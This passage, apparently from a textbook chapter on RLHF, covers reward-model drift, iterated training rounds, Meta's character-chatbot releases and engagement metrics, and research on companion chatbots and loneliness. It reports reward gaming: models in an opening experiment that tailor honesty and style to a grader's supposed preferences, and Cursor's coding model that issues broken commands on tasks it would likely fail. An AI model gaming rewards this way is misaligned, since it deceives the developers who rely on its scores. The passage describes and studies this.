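The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any of the documents, so the notable change is that it rarely broke the promise after the documents said honesty was rewarded. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences on neutral matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks.

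The grader in these documents scored code automatically and did not predict human preferences, so the experiment doesn't show that RLHF has the same effect. If RLHF did, a chatbot might write an honest condolence letter only when it predicted that the reward model would score honesty highly. More preference data might not reveal this, because the letters would look right whenever the reward model was right.

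### Why old judgements lose value

A reward model learns from responses that annotators have already judged, but training changes the responses the language model writes. Suppose a model writes stiff condolence letters, and annotators consistently prefer the warmer letter in each pair. After training, nearly all its letters are warm. Annotators now have to choose between sincere warmth and gushing, and the earlier judgements contain almost no examples of that choice. To learn this distinction, the reward model needs new judgements of the current model's responses, which are called on-policy data.

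Nie and colleagues tested how well reward models perform on data collected after they were trained. They trained four models in succession, each on all the judgements available at the time, and measured how often each model correctly predicted annotators' choices in each batch. The table gives the results for static annotation.

| Reward model trained on data up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
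|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 0.725 | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.575 |
| October | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.557 | 0.555 |
| November | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.725 | 0.619 |
| December | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.742 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, so the September model lost about two-thirds of its advantage over chance within a month. In interactive annotation, accuracy fell from 0.608 on the model's own batch to between 0.500 and 0.513 on later ones, at or barely above chance. Adding new data fixed this without making the reward models less accurate on the old batches.

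The changing chatbot is probably not the only cause. The September model did no worse on December's batch than on October's, though it should have if the chatbot had drifted steadily away from its September version. The batches may also have differed in their characters, prompts or annotation questions, and a reward model may do well on its own batch partly because it has learned those details. Either way, a developer has reason to keep collecting judgements, but if the prompts have changed, new judgements of responses to the old ones won't be enough.

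Meta tested the value of fresh prompts by training two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest chatbot and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the model trained on fresh prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth, a measure of how much active users use the chatbots, and 1.6% more engagement breadth. Each prompt includes the conversation so far, so old prompts contain an old chatbot's replies. Since language models tend to copy the style of earlier turns, training on old prompts may partly teach the new chatbot to copy the old one's style.

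### Repeated rounds

For *Llama 2*, Meta collected more than 1.4 million human preference comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions with RLHF. Before each new version, it gathered judgements of the latest model's responses to keep the reward model accurate. Meta used only rejection sampling for the first versions and later added reinforcement learning.

The third version of Llama 2-Chat was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta had trained it only on samples from the second version, and a skill that is rare in one round's samples can fade in the next. Adding the best samples from all previous versions largely solved the problem.

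Meta repeated the cycle for Llama 3 and gave annotators harder prompts as the model improved. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the reward model was trained on all the preference data collected so far, while DPO used only the latest batches. This makes sense because a reward model has to recognise many kinds of good and bad responses, whereas DPO changes the probability of the exact responses in its data. In the rounds described earlier for Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA also collected new data to address the weaknesses each round had revealed.

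*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared ways of running such rounds in a simulation. A large reward model again took the place of people, and the language model had only 410 million parameters. In the first round, quality collapsed when training went far enough. By the fourth round it no longer collapsed, even when the reward model was trained on only the newest judgements. There were no more of these than in the first round, so the benefit came partly from the judgements being new.

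Training the reward model on the combined judgements from all rounds worked best. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) had proposed combining several reward models within a single round, so that one model's mistakes carry less weight. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the reward models from successive rounds was not significantly better than using the latest one, although combinations became more competitive when the reward models were larger.

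Training was most reliable when each round started again from the original fine-tuned model and used the improved reward model. Rounds that continued from the previous round's language model often couldn't undo earlier over-optimisation. Meta seems to take the more reliable approach with its character chatbots, since their training starts from Llama 3.1 and then applies fine-tuning on newly selected responses, a little DPO and reinforcement learning.

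The gains levelled off after about three rounds. In 2022, Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns. Under simplifying assumptions, their formula implies that splitting the same total distance into *k* rounds adds an amount proportional to log *k*. Going from one round to two adds 0.69 units, and going from three to four adds 0.29. A real product may benefit for longer than the simulation suggests, because its users and their requests keep changing.

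### What to label next

A developer can't label everything in each round, so it has to choose which prompts to label. Low average scores don't reliably identify difficult prompts, and selecting for them gave role-play and romantic chats four times their normal share in Meta's data. Nie and colleagues instead generate several responses to each prompt and favour the prompts with the widest spread of scores.

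Suppose a model writes eight letters for each of two prompts. The letters about a father's death all score between 1.0 and 1.2, while those about a suicide score from −2 to 3. The second prompt is more useful for reinforcement learning because the model sometimes handles it well and sometimes badly, so training can reinforce the better letters. If all eight scores for a prompt were equal, they would provide no training signal for GRPO.

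Meta uses this method to choose prompts for training, which is slightly different from choosing pairs for people to judge. The reward model's scores may be wrong even when they are widely spread. Human judgements are especially useful where the reward model gives each response about a 50% chance of being preferred, or where it has already made mistakes. The retrieval step in Skywork-Reward-V2, described earlier, used both signals.

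A reward model's uncertainty alone is a poor guide to which pairs need more labels, because some pairs are close for people too. The helpfulness reward model for *Llama 2* agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs where they had rated one response significantly better, but on only 54.7% of those where they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. More labels for the second group would mostly add noise, and Meta dropped pairs with responses of similar quality when it trained Llama 3. Before buying more labels, a developer can have several people judge a small sample of the uncertain pairs. If they agree with one another, the reward model is missing something it could learn.

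### Correcting the training examples instead

So far, comparisons have served to train a reward model or to adjust the language model directly. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, argue that when human supervision is unreliable, developers should use comparisons to repair the examples for fine-tuning. Their method works as follows:

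1. Split the examples into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each.
2. Have each model write new responses to the prompts in the half it hasn't seen, so that it can't simply repeat errors it has memorised.
3. Ask annotators to compare each new response with the existing example.
4. Replace the example if they prefer the new response, starting with their most confident choices and changing no more than 15% of the examples per round.
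5. Fine-tune the original model from scratch on the corrected set, and repeat.

Ye and colleagues compared this method with DPO on mathematics, database queries and instructions that included unsafe requests, using small language models to imitate unreliable annotators. In all four set-ups, correcting examples improved the model more than DPO, which gave little or no improvement and sometimes made the model worse. With unreliable comparisons, DPO needed a strong penalty to avoid over-optimisation, but then the model couldn't change enough to unlearn the mistakes from its original examples. Training afresh on the corrected examples avoids this problem.

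They also ran the experiment with people under time pressure. Participants had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 example responses, and 30 seconds to a minute for each comparison. One participant, asked to explain random forests, a machine-learning method, described a forest missing from maps. Another then replaced this with a model's correct explanation. After two rounds of 1,000 comparisons each, GPT-4o judged the model trained on the corrected examples to be better than the one trained with DPO.

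The method depended on comparisons, even when they were unreliable. In the simulated experiments, performance fell when the researchers replaced examples with model-written ones without comparing them first. But DPO improved the models when the comparisons were reliable, and the study did not test reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. Its results therefore apply mainly where both the examples and the comparisons are poor. Meta had done the opposite with *Llama 2* in 2023. It found that the model's responses were often as good as those its annotators wrote, so it stopped collecting examples after 27,540 and spent more of its effort on comparisons.

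Condolence letters are probably closer to Meta's situation, because judging them is easier than writing them. Annotators correcting examples would also leave in any errors they can't detect, such as an invented memory.

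## A complete data flywheel: fifteen versions of Meta's character chatbots

Meta built fifteen versions of its character chatbots between January 2024 and April 2025, training each new version on data from earlier ones. Users create the characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. The first seven versions went to internal testers and small groups of users. Meta launched the product widely on 29 July 2024 and then released eight more versions, three to six weeks apart. Earlier sections drew on individual experiments from this project. Nie and colleagues also describe the whole cycle and report the result of every release, including one that failed.

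### One turn of the cycle

Meta's logs hold millions of conversations between users and characters. Automatic filters remove those that break safety rules or contain high-risk personal identifiers. Meta then discards prompts that mean nearly the same thing as others, so if thousands of users open with the same greeting, only a few of those openings remain.

Meta then adjusts the mix of samples. At least 10% must be the first turn of a conversation, because first impressions matter. No character may supply more than 3% of the conversations. Meta also sets or monitors the shares of different languages, regions, conversation lengths, levels of difficulty and purposes, such as role-play. These limits keep a few popular characters from dominating the sample, but they also make it differ from real traffic. A character with 12% of all conversations would have at most 3% of the sample, so its faults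 would count for at most a quarter of what they would in real traffic.

Annotators then judge the replies, and Meta trains its reward models and a new chatbot, starting again from Llama 3.1 70B. The fine-tuning data includes Llama 3.1's own fine-tuning examples, to preserve general skills, and examples that address specific failures. Reinforcement learning improves only the last reply in a fixed conversation. This avoids simulating the user, but the model gets no reward or penalty for how the conversation continues.

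Meta then tests the candidate on prompts that it keeps out of training. It runs standard benchmarks, calculates how often its reward models score the candidate's replies higher than the current version's, and measures features such as length, emojis, preachy tone and needless refusals. Before the launch, annotators also compared each version with its predecessor. A candidate must pass automated safety tests and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful replies.

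The last step before general release is a seven-day A/B test. Meta typically gives the candidate to a random 10% of traffic and compares it with another 10% that keeps the current version.

### Engagement breadth and depth

Nie and colleagues judge each A/B test by two numbers. Engagement breadth measures how regularly people use the characters. For a group of *n* users and a test with *D* periods, such as days:

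breadth = (1/*n*) × Σ (periods in which the user engaged / *D*)

The sum covers everyone in the group, including people who never opened a chat. Engagement depth covers only those who did:

depth = total engagement / number of users with any engagement

Total engagement seems to be the number of messages users send, which is the example in the report's appendix. The lift is the percentage difference between the two groups:

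lift = 100 × (new version's result / current version's result − 1)

Suppose each group has ten people and the test lasts seven days. In the group with the current version, four people chat. They chat on 7, 4, 2 and 1 days and send 70, 30, 16 and 4 messages, respectively. That makes 14 of the group's 70 person-days, so breadth is 20%. The four people send 120 messages, an average of 30 each, so depth is 30.

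Now suppose the new version leads the lightest user to stop chatting and changes nothing else. Breadth falls to 13/70, or 18.6%. Depth rises to 116/3, or 38.7, a lift of 29%, even though nobody chats more and the total number of messages has fallen. A rise in depth is therefore hard to interpret unless breadth doesn't fall.

### Results before and after the launch

Before the launch, annotators compared the chatbots with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Version 2 won 38.5% of these comparisons and version 7 won 46.2%, so the version Meta had ready for launch still lost slightly more often than it won. Each version also beat its predecessor, but narrowly, winning 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons. Nie and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, and the smallest leads could easily be chance. The leads are more convincing together, because under the Bradley-Terry formula the five small gains after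 version 2 would have raised the win rate against GPT-4o from 38.5% to about 44.7%, close to version 7's actual 46.2%.

The table gives the results for the later versions, with approximate 95% intervals for the A/B tests. The win rates come from the pointwise reward model.

| Version | Win rate on users' conversations | Win rate on internal conversations | Breadth lift | Depth lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
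| 8 (August 2024) | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 |
| 9 (September) | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 |
| 10 (September) | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 |
| 11 (October) | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 |
| 12 (November) | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 |
| 13 (January 2025) | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 |
| 14 (February) | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 |
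| 15 (March) | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 |

The largest lifts were 8.8% in breadth, for version 14, and 19.4% in depth, for version 13. Nie and colleagues state that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but their appendix shows that six did. Each measure rose for seven versions, with a different exception for each. Both gains were statistically significant for four of the six versions (10, 11, 13 and 14).

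Not all of these gains came from preference data. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, and Meta credits that feature with the version's entire gain, a 1.7% lift in breadth. In version 10 the characters began sending pictures without being asked, which Meta considers the main reason for that version's improvement.

The characters also became better at staying in character. In conversations where testers gently challenged them, an AI judge rated 26.6% of version 2's replies as breaking the character's instructions, compared with 5.8% of version 8's. In a broader set of conversations, the share fell less, from about 27% to 16%. Much of this improvement probably came from annotators tagging and rewriting such replies.

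Scores on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, rose from 59.2% to 84.8% between versions 2 and 7, but remained below the ordinary Llama 3 70B model's 87.5%. Scores on nearly every general benchmark also jumped between versions 2 and 3, which suggests that Meta may have switched to a better underlying model.

### The failure of version 12

Version 12 was the best candidate Meta had produced, according to the reward model's scores on users' conversations. The reward model scored its replies above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time. But in the A/B test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The interval for depth runs from roughly −5.6% to −0.2%, so the harm may have been tiny, but there was no sign of the improvement the reward model had predicted.

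Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to over-optimisation, with reinforcement learning pushing the chatbot towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably. The win rate on internal conversations fell to 43.7%, which supports this explanation because the apparent progress on users' conversations didn't carry over to another set of prompts.

The pairwise reward model, Meta's second check, did not detect the problem. It preferred version 12 on users' conversations 66.8% of the time. Both reward models were trained on Meta's preference data, so they could share any error that came from it.

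Meta then adopted two warning signs. The reward model's win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%, though the same report elsewhere gives the limit as 70%. A large gap between the win rates on internal conversations and on users' conversations should count as a sign of over-optimisation.

The 65% limit fits the published results badly. Versions 11, 12 and 14 exceeded it on users' conversations. Version 12 was the failure, but versions 11 and 14 had the largest breadth gains. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, but version 14 reached 68.1%. Apart from version 12, a higher win rate on users' conversations generally went with a larger gain in breadth. A developer who had followed the limit from the start might have avoided version 12 but also given up the best release.

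The gap between the two win rates does better, at 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. There is also good reason to expect it to work, since Bai and colleagues saw a similar gap in 2022 when they compared the reward model used in training with one trained on separate data.

Still, there was only one failure. A measure unrelated to it would rank version 12 first or last among the eight versions a quarter of the time. Meta tracked about thirty measures, so several would probably rank version 12 first or last by chance. A direct test would be to save the chatbot at several points in one reinforcement learning run, for example at win rates of 58%, 64% and 70%, and give each copy to a random group of users. If engagement rose and then fell, Meta would know roughly where to stop, at least for that reward model.

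### Emojis, repetition and Hindi

Meta watches for superficial habits that could earn reward without making a reply better. It checks whether features such as emojis or the stock phrase "I feel like" are more common in the replies annotators chose than in those they rejected, and whether they become more common after each stage of training. If so, Meta can filter the pairs, as described earlier.

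One experiment showed that this may not be enough. Meta removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so the emojis themselves couldn't raise the reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues conclude that the chatbot was copying emojis from earlier turns of the conversations it trained on.

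That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out that the reward model favoured cheerful wording, which the chatbot tends to decorate with emojis. A second run that also removed emojis from the earlier turns would help to separate the two explanations.

Emojis probably don't explain version 12 either. Nie and colleagues say that emoji use spiked in versions 11 and 12 and that they corrected it afterwards. But in their appendix, 16.7% of version 12's replies contained an emoji, compared with 20.2% for version 10 and 27.8% for version 1. The appendix has no emoji figures for later versions, so readers can't check the correction.

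Three other faults needed targeted repairs:

- **Endless replies.** The chatbot sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Meta penalised very long replies during reinforcement learning and left the marker that ends a reply out of the DPO calculation. DPO lowers the probability of everything in a rejected reply, which may have included the signal to stop. These loops became 57.8% less common.
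- **Stock phrases.** "OMG" turned up in about 4% of replies, and "LOL" and "mind blown" in about 3% each. Meta wrote a program that removes overused phrases and repairs broken formatting in both the fine-tuning examples and the conversations used for reinforcement learning. Repetitive phrases fell by 60%.
- **English replies to Hindi speakers.** The reward model itself preferred English replies to Hindi messages, so more training against it would have made the problem worse. Meta collected preference pairs to correct this bias and added examples based on real failures. On a set of difficult cases, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

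The Hindi fix was less complete in wider testing. The share of replies in the right language rose from 62% in version 13 to 86% in version 15. For Hindi written in Roman letters, it rose from 45% to 90% and then fell to 87%. Meta's special test set probably contained the kinds of failure that the new training data covered best.

### Losses in mathematics and coding

Training a general model to be an engaging character made it worse at some other tasks. The table compares two versions with Llama 3 70B.

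| Benchmark | Llama 3 70B | Version 7 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 83.6% | 79.5% | 84.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.1% | 92.3% | 93.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.0% | 50.5% | 58.7% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 80.5% | 77.4% | 76.2% |
| MBPP (coding) | 86.0% | 66.6% | 55.8% |

General knowledge recovered fully and mathematics recovered in part, but the loss on MBPP grew from 19 points to 30. These figures compare finished versions, so they can't show which stage of training caused the losses. The losses may not matter much to someone chatting with a fictional character, but they would matter to a student who asks that character for help with a program. Engagement measures wouldn't necessarily reveal a wrong answer if the student enjoyed it.

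### Two other production cycles

MiniMax, a Chinese company that runs the character apps Talkie and Xingye, also relied on A/B tests until mid-2024. It found them too slow because a test could take a week or longer. Long-term users were attached to their characters' old style, so even a better model could feel wrong to them at first.

MiniMax therefore built an automated test in which language models play both the character and the user for 100 turns. An AI judge checks mainly for errors, such as confusing two characters or speaking on the user's behalf, because people agree more readily on what is wrong with a reply than on what makes one great. MiniMax reports that the results correlate closely with performance in the apps, but gives no figure.

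Unlike Meta, MiniMax uses behaviour such as regenerating a reply or staying longer in a session as signals for reinforcement learning. It filters these signals first and stops training when replies become less varied, often by the second pass through the data. It considers session length a good predictor of satisfaction, though users may also stay out of habit.

Coding assistants offer signals closer to what users want. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company Cursor trains its coding model on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

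Even there, the model learned to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Meta, by contrast, had found that rewarding thumbs-up discouraged clarifying questions. In both cases the reward depended on whether the model asked, regardless of whether it needed to.

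### What a seven-day test can miss

If all eight of Meta's A/B results had lasted, they would compound to gains of about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth. Total engagement did rise over the period, but Nie and colleagues caution that the models were not the only cause. A growing product also gains features, characters and users. Meta could have measured the models' lasting effect by keeping a small random group of users on version 8 for several months.

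A short test can underestimate or overestimate a change's long-term effect. Users may dislike a new style until they get used to it, as MiniMax found, or enjoy it only while it is new. When Facebook sent people fewer notifications, their visits dropped at first but later rose higher than before.

There is direct evidence that the appeal of a friendly chatbot fades. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025) adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, the model Meta's characters are built on, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At the highest setting it joked, expressed emotions and showed interest in the user as a friend might, while at the lowest it was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings and had them talk to the model for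 five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the lead was about 4 points, because participants found the warm versions less engaging over time and the cold ones more engaging. On those trends, the lead would still have been nearly 10 points after five sessions, so a one-week test would have missed most of the decline. Preference judgements have the same limitation because they usually come from a single conversation.

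### Engagement and wellbeing

If the bereaved user returns to the same character every evening for a week, that counts as full engagement breadth, whether the chats help the user sleep or replace phone calls to a sister. Meta lists wellbeing among the purposes of its character chats, but none of the metrics in its report measure it.

Some research suggests that companion chatbots make people less lonely. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, measured people's loneliness before and after a session. Talking to a chatbot companion reduced it about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a separate experiment, a companion reduced loneliness consistently over a week. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard.

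How chatbots compare with human contact is less settled than that result suggests. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which texting daily with another participant, chosen at random, reduced loneliness more than texting daily with a chatbot. The human pairs had briefly met in person first, which may have given them an advantage.

Lonely people may have the most to gain from AI companions. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large survey of Japanese adults that linked using AI companions to higher wellbeing, most strongly among the loneliest. It also cites research that links heavy use to more loneliness and emotional dependence.

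Over longer periods the results are less favourable. After four weeks, Kirk and colleagues found no difference in emotional or social health between people who had talked to warm and cold versions of the model. The warm versions lifted people's mood slightly more right after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over time. People assigned to them were also sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in future. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. For roughly every 23 people assigned to a warm version, one more person showed this pattern than with a cold version.

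A moderately warm setting was the most engaging and also produced the most attachment. A developer choosing a version by its engagement figures would probably have picked it. But participants talked to the model because the study required it. They also all talked to some version of it, so the experiment can't show whether a warm chatbot is better or worse than no chatbot.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 people who had chosen to use the character service Character.AI, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept up more intense use, shared more personal matters or relied more on the chatbots for company had slightly lower wellbeing. They also spent less time with other people in person, which explained most of the link. However, the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time, so loneliness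 could have led people to the chatbots instead of the other way round. The 63% who didn't take part again may also have fared differently.

Random assignment avoids that problem. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became slightly less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have put to ChatGPT. Mood and broader wellbeing did not change significantly. Most participants used ChatGPT for work and practical tasks, so the effect on users of character chatbots could be larger, smaller or the reverse.

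These findings can be reconciled, because a conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening while months of such conversations leave less time for friends. The chatbot's purpose may also matter. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students at several institutions had access to an app designed to support wellbeing. Over six weeks, it improved some of their positive emotions compared with students who didn't have it, though they used it only three or four days a week on average.

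None of this research tested Meta's characters or established that companion chatbots harm people in general. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* describes the evidence that these chatbots reduce loneliness as emerging. It reports that dependence and lost human contact have been documented in some groups of users, but that these effects haven't yet been measured across the whole population.

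Meta is well placed to find out because it already assigns users to different models at random. After several months, it could ask a sample from each group how lonely they feel and how often they see other people. About 1,600 respondents per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, the size that Zhao and colleagues found. That is a small survey for a product with millions of users, but the two groups would have to stay on different models for those months, and most of those asked would have to reply.
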